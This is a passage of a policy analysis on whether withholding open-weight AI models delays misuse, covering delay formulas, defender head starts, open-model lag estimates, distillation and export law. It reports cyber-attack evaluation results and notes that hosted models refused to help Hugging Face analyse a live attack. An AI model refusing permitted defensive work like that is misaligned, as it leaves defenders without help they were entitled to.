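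a = r(V − B)/B.

Suppose V is 100 and B is 40. With a discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 per year, so control is better only if adversaries would need more than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If B is only 10, the threshold rises to 3.15 per year, and control is better even if they would need only four months on average. There is no threshold if B is negative, because release is then worse however fast adversaries are, or if B is greater than V, because release is then better even if they would never have found a substitute.

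A short delay can justify withholding a very dangerous model that brings few benefits, but even a long delay may not justify withholding a model that millions of people would find useful.

Withholding a model has no effect on an adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Only the effect on other misusers, or on irreversible losses, can then justify what defenders and ordinary users give up. People who call restraint futile often describe this case while arguing about one in which the adversary will get a substitute only later.

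The value of a delay also depends on the kind of harm. A year without a tool for fraud or routine hacking prevents a year's worth of victims, even if the tool is released later. If the harm is a single catastrophe that an attacker will attempt as soon as possible, a year's delay may only postpone it. The delay is still very valuable if people use the year to fix software or stockpile vaccines. If they don't, its value comes mostly from the discount rate. At Commey's steep rate of 0.35, a catastrophe a year from now counts for about 30% less than one today. At a rate of 0.03, the reduction would be about 3%, and postponement without preparation would be worth very little.

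### What a straggler gives defenders

To calculate his threshold, Commey makes adversaries faster but keeps the defenders' rate the same. This fits theft, where a stolen copy helps only the thief and whoever the thief shares it with, but not a foreign open-weight release, which defenders can download the same day as everyone else.

Under the invented rates from the channel example, a restraint on domestic release leaves adversaries with foreign release (0.7) and theft and other routes (0.25), for a total of 0.95. Defenders who rely on foreign release alone have 0.7. These happen to be Commey's baseline rates, so the adversaries' advantage is again 0.18 of a discounted year. All of it comes from theft and the other routes that defenders lack. Even with those routes, foreign release comes first about 74% of the time, and both groups then get the capability together.

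The argument that withholding weights mainly delays defenders is strong where theft or covert access is the main route to a substitute. It is weak where the main route is foreign release, because defenders can use the released weights too. Yet people who make this argument tend to cite foreign releases as proof that restraint is futile.

Foreign releases also supply opportunistic misusers, which weakens the case for control. Commey assumes that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release indefinitely. But if foreign laboratories publish an equivalent model, opportunistic misusers can download it too. At a foreign release rate of 0.7 per year, the protection from them lasts 1.43 years on average, and its discounted value falls to a third of what Commey's model gives.

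In the extreme case, a foreign release would give every group exactly what a domestic one would, and no other route exists. If release does a net harm of N per year, and foreign laboratories publish at rate a, domestic restraint prevents a net harm of N/(a + r). For N = 10 and r = 0.35, that is 9.5 units when a is 0.7 and 2.3 when a is 4. A higher foreign publication rate makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which choice is right, because it reduces the harms and benefits of waiting in the same proportion.

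The futility objection is still partly right. Some costs of restraint don't shrink as the delay gets shorter, such as the cost of enforcing a law or the permanent loss of users to a foreign model. If a straggler is only weeks behind, these costs can easily exceed the benefit of the delay.

Defenders may also be slower than adversaries to use the same foreign release. A law might forbid companies to use it, as some American officials were considering for Chinese models in July 2026. Defenders may also lack the hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to guidance from its developer, Moonshot. A ministry abroad may have those, but a small hospital almost certainly doesn't. A government can therefore limit the damage its restraint does to defenders, without releasing anything, by letting them use the foreign model and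 helping them run it.

### Determined and casual misusers

Commey compares four policies. A developer can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. To see which does best, he chooses a range for each of thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness, and tests the policies at 2,048 points spread across those ranges.

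| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 points at which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares in the last column depend on the ranges Commey picked, and he warns against reading the 43.6% for safeguarded release as the probability that it is the right policy. Controlled access wins at 7.7% of points when he narrows the ranges and at 32.3% when he widens them, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%.

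In this model, the choice depends more on how many people would misuse a model only because it was easy to get than on how fast sophisticated adversaries are. The share for controlled access rises from 2.5% in the quarter of points with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It falls from 25.3% in the quarter where sophisticated adversaries are slowest to 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. The futility objection is about these adversaries, since it concerns people who will get the capability somehow.

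The distinction also explains why Commey gives some value to safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. A state agency will remove them, but someone acting on impulse may give up. In his baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% figure looks optimistic, since casual users can download one of the thousands of altered models that CBS News found on Hugging Face.

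Two other features of the model favour release. Commey assumes that open weights bring a general benefit of 0.34 or 0.40 per year and controlled access only 0.08. He calls this ordering his most consequential structural assumption, and he rescales the gaps but never reverses the order. He also assumes that defenders under controlled access have no protective capability until they find their own substitute, so the hosted model helps them only through that small general benefit. In practice many defenders could use the hosted model from the first day, although they can't always rely on it, since hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a live attack in July 2026.

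### A head start for defenders

The defender-first window is meant to delay public release without making defenders wait. Selected organisations receive the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights when the window closes. These organisations get a real head start only if they finish putting their protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

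Commey's fifth proposition gives the probability of this. If defenders deploy at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate a, and the window lasts w years, it is

m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w)).

At the baseline, where m is 2.5 and a is 0.95, a three-month window succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. Extending the window beyond a year adds little, because adversaries are sometimes faster and even a window that never closed would succeed only 72% of the time. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the one-year figure to 84%.

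Exclusive access achieves little when defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. In another of Commey's examples, where m is 0.5 and a is 4, a full year of exclusive access succeeds 11% of the time, and no extension can raise that above one in nine. A release by a straggler outside the restraint has this effect because it raises a without changing the scheduled dates.

The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out leaks from the organisations that get early access. Separately, if only a handful of large companies get early access, they may all be ready in time while thousands of smaller organisations remain exposed.

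Landolt and colleagues study the same policy in more detail for computer security. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory first chooses how long to keep a new model from attackers. Then, for each software flaw, an attacker races to find it and build a working exploit while a defender races to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it.

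Equal access is bad for the defender because the defender's path is longer. Landolt and colleagues estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a given week with various models, and their figures imply average times for a single flaw. If everyone has Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to build an exploit and the defender about 10 to ship a patch. If nobody has it and both use its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks and the defender 13. If only the defender has the new model, the patch ships after 10 weeks and the exploit takes 12. The defender finishes first on average only in this last case, and even then the patch takes another nine weeks to reach everyone.

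Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides and hardly at all on the level they share. For Mythos Preview, the best window in their main calculation is 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When they varied their estimates at random, some window beat both immediate release and a complete embargo in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

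The estimates are rough because they rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which played five imaginary experts to convert benchmark scores into weekly success rates. The length of the window also depends on an assumption about how much is lost through delay. The direction of the result is more credible than the 24-week figure because it follows mostly from defenders having more steps to complete.

The analysis by Landolt and colleagues has a bigger gap for partial restraints, because its attacker can get the new capability only from the laboratory, which therefore controls the delay completely. In effect, the analysis assumes either a universal restraint or a lead longer than the window. At Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, the chance that no substitute appears within 24 weeks is about 65%. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, it is about 16%. A developer with close rivals should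 plan for a shorter window than Landolt and colleagues recommend and put more effort into helping defenders deploy quickly.

### Why followers publish

All of these calculations take the straggler's behaviour as given. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the decision to publish as a move in a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer that publishes gains because outsiders fix faults, extend the model and improve the developer's reputation among possible recruits. Its rivals also gain, because they can study and build on what it published. Publishing is worthwhile if the developer's own gain is larger than the improvement in its best rival's position.

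Suppose a leader stands at 100 and a follower at 60. If the follower publishes its weights, it might gain 5 from the community, while the leader learns little and gains 1. The follower's deficit shrinks from 40 to 36, so it publishes. If the leader publishes, it might also gain 5, but the follower has much more to learn and gains 10. The leader's advantage would fall from 40 to 35, so it doesn't publish. These numbers are invented too, but they follow the pattern Mladenovic and colleagues derive. When every developer keeps its models closed, those furthest behind are the most likely to have a reason to publish.

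The model leaves out misuse, regulation and revenue, and nobody has measured the gains it depends on. Still, it helps explain why leaders who hold back can't expect followers to do the same out of self-interest, since a follower gains from publishing whether or not the leader does. It also helps explain the delay from a partial restraint, because if stragglers are mostly followers, their releases will usually arrive some time after the capability first appeared. A follower that catches up has less reason to publish, since its weights would then be worth more to its closest rival.

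## Who releases outside a restraint, and how far behind they are

The delay model represented stragglers only by the rate at which foreign laboratories publish weights. Real stragglers differ in why they publish and what models they can train, and both differences affect how long a restraint holds.

The most discussed case of 2026 is Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, and take up 1.56 terabytes. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, British and American government testers found it far behind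 the same companies' models at breaking into computers.

### Why stragglers publish

Moonshot is a private company in a country whose government wants such releases. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The report describes state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. The two committees are making a case against Chinese models, and state support doesn't show that officials chose to release any particular one. But a developer with such support can keep releasing models after an ordinary company would run out of money. The support also gives the government a way to stop releases, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access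 to the most advanced models.

Commercial followers publish their weights because free weights win them users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The strategy's weak point is income, as China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

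Some trailing developers have become less open as they look for revenue. Under Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, very large businesses only had to display the model's name. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but not those of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model. A trailing developer may therefore stop publishing its best models for commercial reasons, even if no agreement or law requires it to.

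American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before its closed flagship, GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard tests), gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. An open-weight Qwen model from the month before scores 145.8, so by this estimate OpenAI published a model weaker than one people could already download, and withheld the weights of GPT-5, which was stronger than both. Google likewise publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its flagship models closed. A company can therefore observe a restraint on releasing frontier models while publishing weaker models that a stricter restraint would cover.

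When CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies had reached the open-weight frontier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, lists Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi among China's frontier laboratories. It also reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has caught up with a small Qwen model that people can run on their own machines.

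Developers in smaller countries have mostly lacked the computing power to get near the frontier. Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023, scores 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126.0 for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The French company Mistral came closer in April 2024 with Mixtral 8x22B, which scores 121.2, about the same as a June 2023 version of GPT-4. If such a developer did catch up, its home state might have little reason to stop it from releasing weights, because a small country bears only a small share of any worldwide harm.

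People who modify and republish existing weights need far fewer resources. Removing the safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House committees. Modification can also add ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model, announced in August 2026, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage after the first long training run on huge amounts of text. Z.ai did this work itself, with skills and machines that few others have, but GLM-5.2's weights were public under a permissive licence, so another well-equipped laboratory could have tried the same. Modifiers still depend on somebody else to publish a strong base model first.

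### How analysts measure the lag

Analysts estimate the lag from test scores because nobody can observe when every capability first appears. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model released so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

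The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. This is generous to open models. If the open model's central score has to be higher instead, the average lag is six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter version works. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was released on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared, so a daily average of the lag also counts this growth between releases.

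Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't release some of their best models, and the index can't include a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, though, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model may score below its real ability.

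A model can also catch up with an older model and still be behind the leader. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. By the time GLM-5.2 reached it, the leading closed model already had 60 points.

### The lag in computer attacks

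*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) covers only computer attacks. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months before it.

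The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and this gap sets the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. The range understates how far behind DeepSeek is, because its model did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

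AISI's earlier tests put open models released between January and September 2025 six to ten months behind closed ones. The gap had narrowed by mid-2026, but AISI warned against extrapolating from this because the closed models GLM-5.2 had matched were from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

Kimi K3 did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published four days before the weights were released, used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached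 step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is a rough estimate, but if it is right, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI priced each full run at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's models. The simulation leaves out defenders, and on a real network failed attempts might alert them.

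An average lag is a poor guide to when a particular attack becomes possible. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. This must be right for a danger with a threshold, because once an open model is good enough for an attack, further progress by closed models doesn't make the attack harder, though it may help the defence. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek was not at the frontier of cyber capability in either AISI's or CAISI's tests.

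### Newer figures

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 mostly give longer lags than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capability in October, six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. These figures can't show that the gap widened after May, because they cover narrower abilities than the general index. Testers also disagree about the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its overall measure, whereas AISI had put it five months behind on short cyber tasks.

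Gaps expressed as percentages vary even more. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3% behind the best American one on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware gave the Artificial Analysis scores as 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a difference of 28%. The leading models all do well on LiveBench, where the scores were 81.1 and 83.4, so it leaves little room for a gap. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Neither percentage can be converted into a lag in months.

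The House committees draw a more alarming conclusion, citing an American developer's September report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. If so, open-weight models are about five months behind on this one skill, a gap that AISI's July analysis had left open. Epoch AI's work supports the general point, finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

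### Learning from stronger models

Distillation helps developers make up for a shortage of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind.

American developers say that much of this learning breaks their rules. Anthropic set out its allegations on 23 February 2026 in a post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the post in testimony to the House select committee, along with the committee's own 2025 finding that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to make its reasoning model, R1. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible.

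Moonshot rejects this explanation of K3. The company told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a better architecture makes training more efficient and a stronger model's answers are good training material. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and Moonshot has a reputation to protect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

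The best sign that distillation matters is that a delay and a workaround reportedly followed when it became harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Moonshot found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and began to distil Google's and Meta's instead, according to another anonymous source in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026).

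Protection against distillation is therefore close to a weakest-link good, because even if two companies guard their models well, a follower can learn from a third company's model that is nearly as strong and less carefully guarded. Offering a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives followers less to learn from than hosting it for everybody, but it also excludes other people who might have used it.

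### Chips and falling compute needs

Training a model like K3 still takes many advanced chips, which few companies can get. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence to supply American chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027.

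These estimates come from anonymous insiders, and the companies are already adapting. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai says its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. But if the reports are right, a chip shortage can reduce the number of companies releasing capable models, or at least slow them down, without any rule about weights.

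Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement falls to a third of its previous level every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. Epoch AI puts the training of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version at 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and gives figures between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ for models that Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI have since published. A capability that only a few laboratories could produce at the start would therefore need no more computation after three years than at least five developers have already used to train models whose weights they released.

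The threefold rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took less than a sixth as much computation as GPT-4, from March 2023, and scored higher. This implies that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, released a year earlier. However, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with what Epoch AI's figures suggest was an eleventh of the computation. General progress could not explain so large a drop in so short a time. Comparisons between companies also reflect differences in skill, tuning to public tests and any distillation, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

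| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after three years | Years until 4 × 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 |
| 2.5 times | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| 5 times | 8.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 |

Over this range, the computation required after three years varies by a factor of more than fifteen. The time it takes to reach DeepSeek's level varies much less, from two years to under five. Besides computation, a developer needs data, skilled staff and the resources to run experiments that fail. These needs may keep out some newcomers who could afford the final training run.

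The number of developers at the frontier may stay small, because the leaders spend more each year. But a restraint on a particular dangerous capability has to bind more developers as the cost of reaching that capability falls. A legal threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would miss a model that matched the ability of one trained at the threshold with a twenty-seventh of the computation. Lowering the threshold every year would catch it, but would also cover more developers in more countries, many of them with harmless models.

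## What American, Chinese and European law can reach

American regulators wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into an export rule in January 2025, and two Chinese ministries put the same figure in a draft of their own in October 2026. The European Union uses 10²⁵. The three sets of rules bind different people, cover different acts and treat publication very differently, so their similar thresholds don't show that the three jurisdictions are moving towards a common restraint.

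### American export controls

The United States has come closest to controlling weights through its Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. The regulations apply to anyone who sends a controlled item out of the country, re-exports a controlled American item from another country, or gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

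The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or in a group of close partners. The rule also covered some weights trained in other countries on American-designed chips.

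The control excluded published weights. A summary by the Chinese think tank CCID (2025) describes it as applying to certain advanced closed-weight models. A laboratory would therefore have needed permission to send such a model privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to post it for the whole world. This looks perverse if the aim is to prevent misuse, but makes more sense if the aim is to keep the weights from foreign rivals, who can already get any that are public.

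American export law generally does not cover published information, but regulators can make exceptions. Since 2020 they have controlled computer files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts, even after someone posts the files online. Excluding published weights was therefore a policy choice. A different choice would have given the government grounds to punish an American who posted controlled weights.

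The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the same regulations, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the test was nationality, Anthropic needed a licence to give access to a French engineer in California, just as it did for a bank in Paris.

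Officials call this an "is-informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a licence. It doesn't require a new regulation or a public consultation, so the government can act within days. Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented because the department had extended export controls to both AI models and access to them. The department later authorised access for some trusted partners, then withdrew the order. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin dated 6 July listed the withdrawal, so the order lasted less than four weeks.

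The order concerned hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic had not published either model's weights, the order could have worldwide effect and the department could reverse it. A similar order about a model with public weights could have stopped only the developer's own hosted version.

It is less clear whether officials could use such a letter to stop a planned release of weights. They would have to learn of the release, judge it dangerous and send the letter before publication. The developer might also argue that posting its own weights takes them outside the regulations. A court would then have to decide whether the government can require permission to publish.

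### Free speech, testing and pending bills

That decision would depend partly on Vagle's constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges accepted that source code can be speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights are a harder case because, although researchers publish and study them, nobody can read trillions of numbers as they would read a program.

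If weights count as speech, the government could still regulate what they do rather than what they express. Under the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. The rule also must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publication, or a licence that officials could refuse at will, would probably face a stricter test.

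Constitutional law requires the government to show that a restraint would materially reduce harm, so a developer could raise the futility objection in court by pointing to an equivalent Chinese model and arguing that an American ban would protect nobody. The government would need evidence that the foreign model was not an adequate substitute, or that a delay of some months would give defenders time to prepare. An American restraint may become harder to defend in court the less other countries restrain their own developers.

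The federal government also examines some new models before release under a voluntary arrangement, which reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models for which early testing matters most. The exclusion is not technically necessary, since American and British testers assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights.

Bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Publishing the weights would presumably count as deployment. An earlier Hawley bill would ban exports of AI technology to China. It could cover an ordinary open-weight release, since people in China can download the files. Both bills will lapse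 if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. American law in late 2026 therefore gives the government considerable power over a particular company but includes very little general regulation of publishing weights.

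### How China came to a draft

Beijing had not settled its position when Moonshot released K3 in July. Officials had been holding closed-door talks since June about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies regulators consulted.

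Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that foreign observers had read too much into Xi Jinping's praise of open source in a speech that month, because Xi had also called for security and controllability. Webster had no doubt the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so he inferred from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not considered any of them an unacceptable risk. He thought cyber threats to China's own interests might change their minds, but that fear of domestic dissidents was less likely to, because the state already watches its internet closely.

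On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. Of these, 23 concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, which are separate from China's controls on dual-use goods. The catalogue applies to anyone who transfers listed technology from China to another country. Exporters can't transfer technology on the prohibited list and need a licence for technology on the restricted list.

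### Which models the draft covers

The main entry on models is on the restricted list. It covers a model's weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code and architecture, along with techniques for training it or running it faster. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
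- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Reports disagree about which models China's planned restrictions would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes restrictions on models that both were trained on "important data" and have either at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. China's internet regulator uses "important data" to mean information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. By Bloomberg's account, a very large model trained without such data would be exempt.

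The ministries' text doesn't support that reading. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis of the announcement and its annex, treats the three tests as alternatives and "important data" as a separate ground for control. Akin also lists them separately, and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that crossing any one of the three thresholds was enough. The data entry excludes data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It also excludes models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer meets further conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model excluded from the data entry in this way may still come under the entry on size, computation and ranking.

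For now, Chinese models are covered mainly by the size test. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵. But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and other laboratories were likely to exceed that size with their next releases.

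The two measures differ so much because Chinese laboratories often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model is used for each piece of text. This reduces computation but not the total number of parameters. But a developer could avoid the rule by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is harder to avoid and harder to apply. Rankings can be based on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, so a weak but popular model could qualify through usage alone. The draft doesn't name an organisation whose rankings count.

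Unlike a fixed computation threshold, a ranking keeps up with better training methods. But it measures how a model compares with others rather than how dangerous it is. If the ten leading models could all help make a biological weapon, the eleventh might be able to as well, and it would still pass this test. Next year's eleventh model will probably be more capable than some of this year's top ten.

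### An easier licence for publishing than for selling

The draft does not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For restricted technology that a company wants to publish for the first time, the ministry promises measures such as automatic licensing, so that exports can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents this as support for open-source development.

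Selling weights privately is harder. A Chinese developer that delivers a restricted model to one foreign customer, to run on the customer's own machines, would need an ordinary licence even if it kept the intellectual property. Installing the model in the developer's own data centre abroad is also an export, though it may qualify for an automatic licence. Hosted access from China is exempt because foreign users receive only answers. Putting a lightweight version on phones or computers is also exempt.

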